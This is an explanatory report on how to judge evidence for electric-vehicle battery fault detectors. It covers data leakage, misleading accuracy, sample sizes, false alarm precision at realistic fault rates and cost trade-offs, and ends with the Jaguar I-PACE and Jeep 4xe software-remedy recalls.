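The Truth About Cars' *General Motors Hips Early EV Adopters to Potential Battery Failure* (2017) quotes a GM manager who said the company noticed an anomaly in Bolt data from OnStar, its connected-car service, and investigated. Data sent from cars on the road can therefore reveal a misleading charge reading, but one success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate or false alarm rate.

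There is even less field evidence on current-sensor faults. *A Method to Simultaneously Detect the Current Sensor Fault* (2016) estimated the sensor's error accurately in a simulation and on a test bench with an electric-vehicle battery. On the bench, the researchers could create a known error and check the estimate against it, but the true current in a customer's car is unknown.

Field evidence is thinner for SOC faults than for thermal or voltage faults. Of the 957 faults in Masse's catalogue, only 64 have an SOC label, 35 for cells with too much charge and 29 for cells with too little. All 64 come from data that Xie and colleagues released on one fleet of light electric vehicles. These faults are differences between cells, which makes them closer to voltage dispersion than to a wrong estimate. The catalogue has no fault type for a faulty current sensor or an incorrect SOC. To test a detector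 for those, researchers would have to bring in cars from ordinary use and compare the displayed charge with the charge measured in a calibrated full charge and discharge.

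## When do good test scores mislead?

Test scores mislead when the test is easier than real use, or when a flaw in the test lets a detector score well without recognising faults. The tests in the previous sections range from simulated cells to data from recalled vehicles, so equal scores are not equally strong evidence.

### The ladder of evidence

Evidence for a detector can be roughly ranked by how close it is to real use, and the closer evidence is usually slower and more expensive to gather. A shadow trial falls between tests on recorded data and live use. In a shadow trial, an operator runs the detector on live vehicles and records its alarms without acting on them.

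| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether the detector recognises a fault signal of known size | Whether real faults produce that signal |
| Faults induced in a laboratory | Whether the detector reacts to a real failing cell, and how quickly | Whether it finds faults that develop in ordinary use |
| Replayed field data | Whether readings from real cars contain enough information to separate faulty from healthy ones | Whether the alarm would have arrived in time, despite gaps and delays in the data |
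| Shadow trial | How many alarms the live system raises, and which cars later fail | Whether acting on the alarms prevents harm |
| Live use with inspected alarms | What share of the alarms are real defects | How many faults the detector misses, unless someone also follows the cars without alarms |

*Multi-model collaborative early warning for battery systems with integrated fiber optic sensors* also shows that laboratory lead times depend on the chosen failure. Its system warned more than 700 seconds ahead when a battery module overheated in one spot, but only about 167 seconds ahead when the cause was overcharging. Both times count back from the moment when the voltage changed by 1 volt per second, which the researchers took as the alarm rule of a conventional BMS, so they measure the lead over that alarm rather than the time before a fire.

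Faults in ordinary use may also have different causes from laboratory faults. The 25 grid-storage modules that Wong and colleagues studied stayed within their voltage limits and at safe temperatures, and their currents were low enough that a full charge would take more than two hours. Each module still developed a faulty cell group. Wong and colleagues think gradual internal degradation is a more likely cause than electrical or thermal abuse.

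Most of the vehicle studies described so far, including those of DyAD, DeFault and the 515-vehicle fleet of Cao and colleagues, replay recorded data. Xie and colleagues also tested recalled batteries in a laboratory. Such tests can confirm that particular faults were real, but an operator also needs to know what share of all alarms point to real faults.

When an alarm leads a technician to replace a suspect pack, nobody can observe whether that pack would have caught fire. Inspecting the pack can confirm that it had a defect, but not that replacing it prevented a fire.

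### When the same car is in the training and test data

Every car has quirks, such as a slightly offset sensor or an owner who always charges to 80%. If snippets from one car are in both the training and the test data, a detector can learn to recognise the car and recall its label. This is a form of data leakage, in which a detector scores well by relying on a connection that would not exist in real use.

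A model can easily pick up the quirks of individual cars. When Zhou and colleagues plotted raw charging data from two cars for their BatteryBERT study, the two cars' points formed largely separate clusters.

Some of the clearest measurements of how much test scores can mislead come from research on bearings in rotating machines. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault diagnosis* (Vieira, Bauler et al., 2025) cites earlier studies in which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when models were tested on bearings not used in training. Part of that fall could have come from training on fewer bearings. Vieira and colleagues ruled this out in their own experiments by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test data.

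They also built an artificial example with 24 healthy and 24 faulty bearings. Three features carried information about the fault, and 48 others only identified the bearing. The best possible accuracy on a new bearing was 90.3%, but classifiers exceeded it when tested on bearings from their training data. This leak also changed which method looked better. Logistic regression scored higher on bearings from the training data because it memorised them, while a small decision tree did better on new ones once the training data included at least four bearings.

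The problem is common in that field. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one did not explain its split. All 18 reported scores above 94%.

BatteryBERT and DeFault avoid this flaw by keeping each vehicle's data together, although Li and colleagues mention this only in their paper's supplement.

Leaks can also occur when a researcher scales the readings using averages from the whole dataset, or tries ten models and reports the one with the best test score. In both cases, the test data have influenced the detector.

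### High accuracy from the healthy majority

Vieira and colleagues write accuracy as

accuracy = (1 − p) · (1 − FPR) + p · TPR

where p is the share of faulty cases, FPR is the false alarm rate and TPR is the detection rate. In DyAD's dataset, 55 of the 347 cars are faulty, so p is 15.9%. A detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 84% there. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of healthy cases passed, would be only 50%.

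DeFault's accuracy of 0.96 could also mislead. Li and colleagues average the scores for each category, and a classifier could get high accuracy for a rare fault without ever predicting it. They describe this "accuracy paradox" as a weakness of the simpler methods they compared with DeFault. DeFault's F1 score of 0.84 is more informative than its accuracy.

AUROC does not depend on the share of faulty cases, but a detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a poor false alarm rate. Vieira and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 80.8% for one type of bearing fault, but at a setting that caught 90% of those faults, it would also have raised an alarm in 46% of the cases without one. *LIBAD* (2026), a benchmark for inspecting battery electrodes in factories, therefore emphasises the false alarm rate at a detection rate of 95%. Studies of vehicle detectors could easily add this figure, which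 would be more informative to an operator than AUROC.

### What generated faults can prove

Liu and colleagues presented the Battery Fault benchmark, which consists of 1,000 simulated cars, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They used confidential fleet data to calibrate the generator, which first produces a realistic current and then calculates the cell voltages.

The table shows how the paper's best classifier did on cars that were not in its training data. The F1 score is an average over four categories: healthy and the three types of fault.

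| Test data | F1 score | Faulty cars labelled healthy | Healthy cars labelled faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFP, charging | 0.89 | 4 of 26 | 4 of 99 |
| LFP, discharging | 0.93 | 2 of 25 | 1 of 99 |
| NCM, charging | 0.89 | 4 of 26 | 2 of 99 |
| NCM, discharging | 0.86 | 4 of 25 | 3 of 101 |

The classifier missed between 8% and 16% of the faulty cars. When Liu and colleagues split the data by segment instead of by vehicle, so that one car could be in both the training and test sets, the F1 scores were about the same, from 0.86 to 0.92. Leakage could still inflate scores in real fleets. The vehicle-level test requires one prediction per car, which may be an easier task, and generated cars may lack the quirks that make real ones recognisable.

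The classifier recognised all 13 self-discharging LFP cars from their discharging data, a result that looks too good. In 32 of the dataset's 40 self-discharging LFP cars, the leak is mild, at 0.2 to 1 ampere-hour a day. Such a leak would change the plateau voltage of a 150 ampere-hour LFP cell by roughly a millivolt a day at most. The classifier may have detected a difference that had built up over many days, or it may have learned to recognise a trace that the generator leaves in faulty cells.

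Liu and colleagues checked realism by plotting real and generated samples as points in two dimensions, where the two kinds mixed. A network may still use differences that such a plot hides. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the generated data are equivalent to real fleet data, and they recommend further training on real data before practical use. They also describe the generated temperatures as only a qualitative reference, so the benchmark provides little evidence about thermal alarms.

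Generated faults are still useful because their type and size are known exactly. A developer can shrink a simulated leak step by step until the detector misses it, which is impossible with customers' cars. A detector that misses large, clean, generated faults probably isn't ready for real ones. Catching generated faults is much weaker evidence that a detector is ready, because the people who designed the faults also decided what they would look like.

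### Uncertain labels

Test scores can mislead when faulty cars are labeled healthy. The labels in DyAD's dataset began with drivers' reports, so a car whose driver noticed nothing would presumably count as healthy, even if a cell was slowly failing. If 5 of the 292 "normal" cars had such a fault, the study would count each one the detector flagged as a false alarm and each one it missed as a correct result.

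Other researchers can't apply the DeFault labeling rules to a new fleet because the BMS manufacturer's full diagnostic method is confidential. A cell's label can also change between charging cycles as its fault develops, so a snippet from around the change could reasonably have either label.

Even taking a battery apart may not reveal the cause of a fault. Wong and colleagues did not know the type of fault in their modules' faulty cell groups, and they assumed that the other 13 groups in each module were healthy.

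### Alarms credited in hindsight

A researcher who knows that a car failed in June can search its records for an earlier alarm and count it as a warning. With enough data, there will nearly always be one. Suppose a detector raises alarms at random on 1% of snippets, and a car charges 200 times in the year before it fails. The chance of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

This random detector would seem to catch 87% of failures, and in 63% of all cases its first alarm would come a seemingly excellent six months or more ahead. Testers can reveal the problem by applying the same rule to healthy cars over the same number of charges, since the detector would flag 87% of those too.

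Zhang and colleagues removed the data from around each failure, so DyAD could not score well just by recognising batteries that had already failed. But it raised alarms throughout the faulty cars' records, which left the lead time unknown. These alarms may mean that the defect was there all along, or that DyAD responds to some lasting feature of those cars that has little to do with the fault.

### A new carmaker, chemistry or climate

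Testing a detector on cars that weren't used to train it can show that it works on new cars from the same fleet, but provides little evidence about other fleets. All 99 vehicles in the DeFault study have the same pack design, for example, so even a perfect score would not show that the detector works on another design.

Battery readings can differ between carmakers. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Battery health reporting fails independent validation across manufacturers*, followed 1,114 vehicles from Hyundai, Kia, Genesis, Audi and Volkswagen for 375 days. They compared state of health, the BMS's own estimate of how much capacity a battery has kept, with capacity measured from charging data. Among light commercial vehicles, measured capacity differed by 24.7% between the most heavily used quarter of the vehicles and the least heavily used quarter, but reported state of health differed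 by only 0.4 percentage points. More than 380 Audi and Volkswagen cars did not report state of health. The resolution of the pack voltage also varied, from about 0.5 to 2.6 millivolts per cell.

A detector that relies on state of health could work in one fleet but receive a nearly meaningless input, or none, in another. Park and colleagues found that models of battery health worked across related vehicle platforms but failed on a different architecture. A simple physical marker did better: as an NCM battery loses lithium, the main peak in its charging curve moves to a lower voltage. A threshold of 3.67 volts separated degraded from healthy vehicles with 74% to 89% accuracy, even on platforms left out when the threshold was set. These results concern ageing rather than faults, but they suggest that features with a physical explanation are safer for a detector used across several carmakers.

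Evidence on battery chemistry is weaker. In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues report separate results for NCM and LFP cars, but they don't report how well a detector trained on one chemistry works on the other.

Park and colleagues found no significant link between outside temperature and battery health, probably because the cars heat and cool their packs. But that result comes from Korean driving conditions and may not hold in harsher winters. Cold weather can also alter a detector's inputs while the battery stays healthy, as in the Volvo models whose displayed charge drops after they are parked in the cold.

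### How many faults does a test need?

Even a flawless test can't prove much with few faults. If a detector finds all of n independent faults, the 95% lower bound on its true detection rate is

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

For the 55 faulty cars in DyAD's dataset, this gives 94.7%. A detector that misses about one fault in 19 would still have a 5% chance of finding all 55. To demonstrate higher rates, the number of faults has to rise steeply:

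| Detection rate to demonstrate | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Real results are even less certain. Liu and colleagues' classifier flagged 22 of 26 faulty LFP cars (85%) during charging, but the lower bound on its true detection rate is 68%. Boberg and Segerlund's network found 4 of 5 failing batteries, for which the lower bound is 34%.

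The calculation counts independent faults, and snippets from the same car are not independent. DeFault's 47,968 samples include internal short circuits from only 23 vehicles. Even if DeFault had detected the fault in all 23, the lower bound would be 88%. Cars with cells from the same bad production batch are not fully independent either, because a detector that recognises the fault in one will probably recognise it in the rest.

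Zhang and colleagues put the battery fault rate at 0.038% to 0.075%, apparently per year, based on 1.2 million electric vehicles in Chinese cities. At those rates, collecting 299 faults would take between 400,000 and 790,000 car-years of driving. A single operator can't collect that much evidence in a reasonable time, so a claim of 99% detection would need data from carmakers or a national monitoring platform.

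### A test design that avoids these flaws

A convincing test on recorded data would go as follows:

1. The developers fix the detector, its threshold and its alarm rule before anyone opens the test data. They also define in advance what counts as a fault and how early an alarm must come.
2. They put all the data from each car in either the training or the test set, and keep cars with cells from the same suspect batch together.
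3. They reserve at least one carmaker, one chemistry and one winter entirely for testing, and report each result separately.
4. They replay the readings in the order in which the server received them, including the gaps, and record the time of every alarm.
5. Engineers who don't know which cars raised alarms make the diagnoses, using measured capacity and self-discharge and opening packs where necessary.
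6. The developers run a simple rule on the same cars, such as a limit on each cell's deviation from the median voltage, to find out whether the learned detector adds anything.
7. They report the results in cars, giving the faults found and missed for each fault type, the false alarms per car per year, the lead time for each fault, and the confidence bounds.

The same fixed detector can then go into a shadow trial, where nobody knows the outcomes yet.

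In both kinds of test, the hardest part is finding the missed faults. If engineers inspect 300 randomly chosen cars without alarms and find no defects, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such cars are faulty. But at the fault rates Zhang and colleagues give, 300 cars would contain about 0.1 to 0.2 faults on average, so a detector that never raised an alarm would probably pass the same check. The developers would do better to follow every car without an alarm through workshop, recall and fire records for at least a year, and to inspect only the cars that another method flags.

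## How many false alarms come with each real fault?

Battery faults are so rare that most of a fleet detector's alarms will be false, even if the detector is fairly good. Take 100,000 vehicles and suppose that 0.05% of them, or 50, develop a fault within a year. A detector that finds half of the faults and flags 1% of the healthy vehicles gives this result:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty vehicles | 25 | 25 |
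| Healthy vehicles | about 1,000 | about 98,950 |

Only 25 of the 1,025 or so alarms are real, a precision of 2.4%. In general,

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

where p is the share of vehicles that develop a fault, TPR is the detection rate and FPR is the false alarm rate, both counted here in vehicles per year. Before an alarm, the odds that a vehicle has a fault are 1 to 1,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by TPR/FPR, which is 50 here, and so raises them to about 1 to 40. For half of the alarms to be real, a detector that finds half of the faults could flag only 0.025% of the healthy vehicles.

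Demonstrating such a low rate takes a very large test. DyAD's dataset has 292 healthy cars, and a detector that flagged none of them could still have an underlying false alarm rate of 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.025% would take about 12,000 healthy cars without a single false alarm.

### Published detectors at a realistic fault rate

The table applies the same arithmetic to published test results, as if each detector were used in this fleet. In *Enhancing safety of lithium-ion batteries in sustainable energy systems*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) detected 94% of minor short circuits in a six-cell laboratory module, with a 3% false alarm rate. The XGBoost classifier in *Early warning of power battery faults* found 60% of faults, and its published scores imply a false alarm rate of about 3.5%. The table also includes the best network that Boberg and Segerlund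 tested on Volvo's cars.

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 94% | 3% | 47 | 3,000 | 1.5% |
| *Early warning of power battery faults* | 60% | 3.5% | 30 | 3,500 | 0.8% |
| Boberg and Segerlund | 80% | 3.7% | 40 | 3,700 | 1.1% |

The XGBoost classifier had a precision of 75% in its own test, where about 15% of the cases were faulty. The table probably understates the laboratory detector's false alarms, because it treats the 3% as a yearly rate per vehicle. A detector that checks a battery many times a year has many chances to raise a false alarm.

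A balanced test set, like the one Chen and colleagues used for SynForceNet, distorts precision even more. On such a set, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate has a precision of 95%. If 0.037% of the points are anomalous, as in their full data, the same detector has a precision of 0.7%.

### How rare are battery faults?

The 0.05% in the example is within the 0.038% to 0.075% range that Zhang and colleagues estimated from 1.2 million electric vehicles in large Chinese cities. They based the estimate on incidents that manufacturers reported to Tsinghua University, and can't publish the reports because the manufacturers asked for anonymity. Across that range, the example detector's precision would be between 1.9% and 3.6%.

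Public datasets can't provide a better estimate, because researchers usually collect faulty batteries on purpose. Masse notes that 87 of the 99 vehicles in the DeFault study had at least one fault. Masse also warns against inferring a failure rate from the large collection of lead-acid batteries, because the researchers deliberately chose similar numbers of batteries with and without capacity loss.

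Fires are rarer than faults. Zhu Xichan, a vehicle safety expert at Tongji University, puts the probability of an electric-car fire below 0.005%, according to the *China Securities Journal* article *新能源汽车起火难题破解进行时* (李, 2025). If that is a yearly figure, the fleet of 100,000 would have fewer than 5 fires a year, compared with about 10 at the Danish rate. If the detector caught half of the faults that cause these fires, roughly one alarm in 200 to 400 would concern a car that was going to catch fire.

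### What is an alarm worth?

A precision of 2.4% sounds useless, but it may still be worth inspecting every flagged car if a missed fault costs far more than an inspection. Zhang and colleagues calculate the expected cost per vehicle as

cost = p · (1 − TPR) · c_f + [p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR] · c_r

where c_f is the direct cost of a battery fault and c_r is the cost of an inspection. The first term is the cost of missed faults. The bracket is the share of vehicles that the operator inspects, made up of the faulty vehicles the detector finds and the healthy ones it flags by mistake. Zhang and colleagues put c_f at 1 to 5 million yuan and c_r at 8,000 to 55,000 yuan.

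With 3 million yuan for a fault and 30,000 for an inspection, the example detector costs

0.0005 × 0.5 × 3,000,000 + (0.00025 + 0.009995) × 30,000 = 750 + 307 = 1,057 yuan

per vehicle per year. Without a detector, the fleet would pay for all 50 faults, which comes to 1,500 yuan per vehicle. The detector stops saving money once its false alarm rate reaches about 2.5%. At that point, one alarm in 100 is real, and a fault costs 100 times as much as an inspection. The general rule is that inspections pay for themselves if precision is higher than c_r/c_f.

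The result depends heavily on the costs:

| Fault cost (yuan) | Inspection cost (yuan) | No detector | Example detector | Break-even false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 8,000 | 2,500 | 1,332 | 15.6% |
| 3 million | 30,000 | 1,500 | 1,057 | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 55,000 | 500 | 813 | 0.4% |

The fault cost is much lower in *新风险防控体系落地,新能源车能更安全吗?* (吴, 2025), an article in *China Consumer News*. It reports that China's market regulator dealt with 103 vehicles at high risk of fire and avoided losses of 15.45 million yuan. That is exactly 150,000 yuan per vehicle, which looks more like the price of a car than the full cost of a fire. At that value and 30,000 yuan per inspection, one alarm in five would have to be real for inspections to break even. The article doesn't give the number of false alarms.

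The equation also counts only the cost of an inspection for each fault found, although the operator may have to replace the pack, and it assumes that every inspection finds the fault in time. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026), which uses a similar cost model for other equipment, notes that real costs also depend on when the first alarm comes and whether repeated alarms add further costs.

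Using the middle of each range, Zhang and colleagues report a yearly cost per vehicle of 850 yuan for DyAD, 1,260 to 1,620 yuan for four other methods and 1,690 yuan for the simple variation rule. With the same values, having no detector would cost about 1,695 yuan, so DyAD saves about half of that and the variation rule saves almost nothing.

DyAD's figure is probably too optimistic. At those mid-range values, missing half of the faults costs about 850 yuan, so the figure includes almost nothing for false alarms. But a sample of 292 healthy cars is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of 1%, which would add about 315 yuan.

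Zhou and colleagues report a cost of 93 yuan for BatteryAgent and compare it with 850 yuan for DyAD. However, they used a fault rate of 0.038%, a fault cost of 5 million yuan and an inspection cost of 8,000 yuan, so the two figures are not comparable. With their values, the example detector would cut costs by 46%, compared with 31% with the mid-range values.

### Why the cheapest setting misses half of the faults

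At its lowest-cost threshold, DyAD found only about 50% of the faults. A lower threshold would have found more, but the extra inspections would have cost more than finding those faults would have saved.

In the fleet of 100,000, each additional percentage point of false alarms means about 1,000 more inspections, which cost 30 million yuan. Finding one more fault saves just under 3 million. Lowering the threshold therefore saves money only if it finds at least 10 more of the 50 faults for every extra percentage point of false alarms. The first few faults are usually easy to distinguish from healthy batteries, but the rest are increasingly similar to them, so at some point lowering the threshold further costs more than it saves.

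Suppose a lower threshold raises the detection rate from 50% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 5%. The operator finds 15 more faults but inspects about 4,000 more healthy vehicles. The cost per vehicle rises from 1,057 to 1,811 yuan, which is more than it would be with no detector.

Boberg and Segerlund measured this kind of trade-off on Volvo's cars. They varied the ratio of healthy to faulty examples in training, which has a similar effect to moving the threshold. One of their networks gave these results on the cars used for tuning:

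| Healthy examples per faulty one | Failing batteries found | Found at least 7 days ahead | Healthy cars flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 6 | 5 | 44.4% |
| 10 | 6 of 6 | 4 | 8.8% |
| 100 | 5 of 6 | 3 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 3 of 6 | 1 | 0.1% |

A stricter detector also warns later. For one car, the warning time fell from 58 days to 12 and then to 2 as the detector became stricter, and the strictest version missed the failure. An operator who needs a week to arrange a workshop visit should therefore choose the threshold based on how many faults it detects at least a week ahead.

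A threshold that works on one group of cars may not work on another. The network that Boberg and Segerlund judged best flagged 1.4% of healthy cars during tuning but 3.7% in the final test. At the example costs, that difference alone could turn a saving into a loss.

### Is the cheapest setting safe enough?

At the cheapest setting, the detector would miss 25 faults a year in this fleet, some of which could end in a fire. The people at risk, such as passengers or neighbours who share a garage, have no say in the choice of setting and don't receive the savings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their direct costs leave out damage to a carmaker's reputation. They don't itemise the cost of a fault, so it is unclear how far it covers injuries, though Zhou and colleagues describe the 5 million yuan as including potential injuries and liability.

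The missing costs could be added to the comparison. If a fault costs more than about 8 million yuan, the 80% setting becomes cheaper than the 50% one. But then the fleet's safety depends on a disputed price for an injury, and a company could justify almost any threshold by choosing a price that suits it.

Setting a minimum detection rate avoids that problem. The operator first decides, for example, that the detector must find 80% of faults, then looks for the cheapest way to meet that requirement. Boberg and Segerlund similarly put detection first and then reduced false alarms. Proving that a detector meets the minimum is difficult, because even if it finds every fault in a test, the test must include 14 independent faults to demonstrate a rate of 80%.

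Graded responses make each false alarm less of a burden, so operators can accept the additional false alarms that come with a high detection rate. CSAE (2025), a draft standard from the China Society of Automotive Engineers, distinguishes an online assessment of monitoring data from a quick on-site inspection. The inspection includes insulation, internal resistance and charging tests, and doesn't require technicians to open the pack.

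Suppose an engineer reviews each alarm for 500 yuan, correctly dismisses 90% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones. With the more sensitive 80% setting, the fleet compares like this:

| | Inspect every alarm, 50% setting | Review first, 80% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 1,025 | 5,038 |
| Full inspections | 1,025 | 536 |
| Faults found | 25 | 36 |
| Cost per vehicle | 1,057 yuan | 606 yuan |

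In this invented example, the review finds more faults with about half as many inspections. The benefit depends on whether the reviewer has information that the detector lacks, such as a new resistance measurement or the balancing record. An engineer who looks at the same voltage curves may make the same mistakes. The review also has to be quick, because a fault can get worse while the car waits. A minimum detection rate combined with a cheap second check seems the best of these options.

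A false alarm rate should include lower-grade warnings if each one leads to a phone call or a workshop visit. In a test on 100 healthy samples, BatteryAgent raised no false fault alarms, but Zhou and colleagues counted its intermediate "warning" grade separately.

### From one charge to a year of charging

A low false alarm rate per charging snippet can still add up to many false alarms over a year. If snippets are independent, a rate of 0.1% per snippet gives a healthy car that charges 200 times a year a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The detector would flag about 18,100 healthy cars in the fleet each year. To flag only 1% of healthy cars in a year, it would need a false alarm rate of 0.005% per snippet.

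In practice, snippets are not independent. At 0.1% per snippet, the fleet's 20 million charges produce about 20,000 false alarms. If these occur at random, they affect about 18,000 cars. But if they all come from cars whose odd sensor triggers an alarm on every tenth charge, they affect only 1,000 cars, 20 times each. Logged faults do cluster by car. Among the ten cars in *VBFDD-Agent for Electric Vehicle Battery Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, some had frequent fault records and one had none. Cold weather could also set off alarms in many cars in the same week and overwhelm the workshops.

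The same uncertainty affects monthly rates. Huawei advertises a cloud service that warns of thermal runaway and other serious faults 24 hours ahead, with a detection rate above 90% and a false positive rate below 0.1% per month. If that rate counts vehicles, up to 1.2% of healthy vehicles could have a false alarm in a year when different ones are affected each month, or about 0.1% when the same ones are affected every month. Huawei's separate alarms for short circuits and inconsistent cells have a false positive limit of 0.4% per month, or up to 4.8% per year.

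Detectors that check readings every second need far lower false-alarm rates per test. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers a system with 100,000 sensor channels. To limit random false alerts to one every ten days, each test can raise one only about once in 86 billion times. That requires a threshold nearly seven standard deviations from normal, which can miss a slowly developing fault. The paper recommends keeping hard limits for immediate danger and otherwise checking whether a deviation persists. In a battery, persistence checks would filter out random noise, but a constant sensor offset would pass every check and could still cause a false alarm.

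### How people respond to repeated false alarms

Boberg and Segerlund say that false alarms cause customers unnecessary trouble and cost the company a lot of money. But none of the detector studies described so far, including theirs, measured whether drivers or technicians start to ignore alarms after many false ones.

At a precision of 2.4%, a technician who handles 20 alarms a year has a 61% chance of seeing no real faults that year, so technicians may start to dismiss alarms without looking. If they dismiss a fifth of all alarms this way, the effective detection rate falls from 50% to 40%. In the example fleet, they would skip about 205 inspections and save 6 million yuan, but miss 5 more faults, at a cost of 15 million yuan.

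Drivers don't always follow even a justified warning. NHTSA (2026) describes a recall of 189 Volvo EX30s whose batteries may short-circuit and overheat. Volvo advised owners to limit charging to 70% until a dealer had repaired the car. In May and June 2026, it sent an app message, *Fire risk from charging over 70%* (Volvo, 2026), to owners whose cars had still charged above that level. The message doesn't give their number or reasons, and some may have forgotten or needed the range. An operator should therefore check whether drivers have followed a charging limit, especially those who have had false alarms before.

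## What happened when carmakers relied on software to find dangerous cells?

When a carmaker learns that some of its batteries may catch fire, it can replace all of them or install software to find the dangerous ones and replace only those. Jaguar, Jeep and Volkswagen chose software. Their recalls show how battery fault detectors performed in cars on the road, after owners had begun to rely on them.

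None of the recall filings by these carmakers, or by Ford and Toyota, describes the software as machine-learned. The closest description is in a sample customer letter in Jaguar Land Rover's workshop bulletin *Battery Energy Control Module (BECM)* (2025). The letter tells owners that the software "learns the condition of the battery pack" for 30 days. This probably just means that it needs 30 days of readings.

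Most of the lessons still carry over, because a learned detector can also miss a kind of defect that its developers don't know about, contain a programming error or never reach the car. Other lessons may not. Engineers can read a hand-written rule and find the mistake, which is much harder with a neural network. But a detector trained on healthy batteries might have flagged odd cells before anyone knew the cause, though the filings don't show whether it would have. A classifier trained on known faults would have had almost nothing to learn from, since Jeep's maker had only eight field reports when it announced its first software remedy.

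Most of the details below come from "Part 573" reports, which carmakers file with the US regulator NHTSA when they recall vehicles. NHTSA publishes the reports, but they give the carmaker's own account of what went wrong.

### Jaguar: from a software update to a buyback

JLR opened an investigation after reports of fires in the I-PACE, its electric SUV, in February 2022. In 2023 it recalled cars from model years 2019 to 2024 and updated the software in their battery control modules. The repair needed no parts, according to JLR's *Battery Energy Control Module (BECM) software update* (2025).

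The new software monitors the battery's electrical state. If it detects a risk, it limits charging to 75% and warns the driver to visit a workshop. The technician there sees a fault code for a deviation in battery voltage, according to *November Shop Foreman Conference Call*, a presentation for Jaguar workshops. The technician then asks for technical help to confirm which modules are faulty before ordering parts. Because the software can take up to 30 days to analyse a battery, JLR told owners to keep parking away from buildings for 30 days after the update.

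This design was reasonable because the automatic response was limited and a person checked the car before an expensive repair. The first problem was installation. Cars from model year 2021 onwards could receive the update over the air, but the 2019 and 2020 cars needed a workshop visit. In September 2023 JLR began investigating a car that had overheated even though a dealer had reported the update as complete. It found that some dealers had used unapproved equipment or had not completed the procedure, leaving the old software on the control module.

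The software supplier then told JLR that the latest files for the 2019 and 2020 cars contained an error in the diagnostic strategy. Cars with those files could not fully detect problems in the battery modules. A car could therefore lack protection either because a dealer had not installed the update or because the installed update was faulty. The owner could not have known about either problem.

On 10 January, 4 July and 5 July 2024, three 2019 I-PACEs in the US caught fire after receiving the update. JLR reviewed what the software could do and concluded that it did not protect the 2019 cars well enough. In August 2024 JLR decided on a further recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V633* (2025), and temporarily limited the cars' charge to 80%. In November 2024 it decided to buy the cars back. The recall covers 2,760 cars, which is every 2019 I-PACE in the US except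 those dealt with separately in an earlier recall.

If all three burnt cars belonged to that group, the fire rate in 2024 was about 11 per 10,000 cars, roughly ten times the Danish rate for electric and hybrid cars. With only three fires, the underlying rate could be from about 2 to 32 per 10,000. JLR also singled out this group because of its fires, so the figure doesn't apply to I-PACEs in general.

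JLR told NHTSA that owners of updated cars were "under the impression that their vehicle is protected", though the 2019 cars might not be. It rightly listed this under the safety risk, because an owner who believes the software is monitoring the battery will go back to charging it fully and parking the car in the garage.

The filing doesn't give the software version in each burnt car, so the cause of the misses is unclear. The supplier's error may have caused them, or the detector may have been unable to recognise some defects even when it worked as intended. JLR said it chose the buyback to resolve the matter quickly for customers, which suggests it didn't expect a corrected update to solve the problem soon.

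Even the temporary charge limit had installation problems. JLR audited the first 20 repair records and found 3 cars for which a dealer had claimed payment although the limit might not have been applied. It then checked the other repair logs by hand and eventually recalled 80 cars, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V927* (2025) describes. Setting a charge limit is much simpler than detecting a bad cell, and JLR discovered the failures only because it compared the dealers' claims with their diagnostic equipment's records.

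The diagnostic software flagged some modules as showing signs of a folded anode tab, a defect in the metal strip that connects a cell's negative electrode. According to the version of the buyback report that JLR submitted in November 2025, the supplier, LG Energy Solution, was still inspecting those modules. JLR has not told NHTSA how many of them were defective, so the detector's precision cannot be calculated from the filing.

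### Jeep: three recalls for the same battery

FCA US, the Stellantis company that builds Jeeps, has recalled its 4xe plug-in hybrids three times because of battery fires. Plug-in hybrids have both an engine and a battery that the owner can charge. The estimated number of defective vehicles in the table is FCA US's own percentage multiplied by the number of vehicles.

| Recall | Vehicles | Estimated number with the defect | Cause, as FCA US understood it | Fires in vehicles with the previous software |
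|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23V-787, November 2023 | 32,125 | 320 | Unknown | No previous software |
| 24V-720, September 2024 | 154,032 | 1,540 | Probably separator damage combined with other factors | 3 |
| 25V-741, October 2025 | 320,068 | 16,000 | The same, with the other factors still under investigation | 9 |

For the first recall, FCA US selected Wranglers whose cells Samsung SDI had made between January and October 2021. The company stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-787* (2023) that it had not identified the defect, but it still chose a software remedy. Dealers would update the battery's control module and replace the pack only if the software set a fault code. According to InsideEVs' *Jeep Recalls 194,000 Plug-In Hybrid SUVs Over Battery Fire Risk*, an internal investigation had found eight fires. All eight vehicles were parked and switched off, and six were connected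 to chargers, so a detector that worked only while someone was driving would have been of little use.

FCA US's *High Voltage Battery* (2024) explains the test to dealers. The technician installs the software, charges the pack to at least 90% and leaves the vehicle outdoors for two three-hour "sleep cycles", during which the diagnostic runs. The pack must be warmer than −7 °C. The dealer's equipment then shows either that the procedure is complete or that the pack needs replacing. FCA US expected very few replacements and told dealers not to replace a pack unless the test showed it was necessary.

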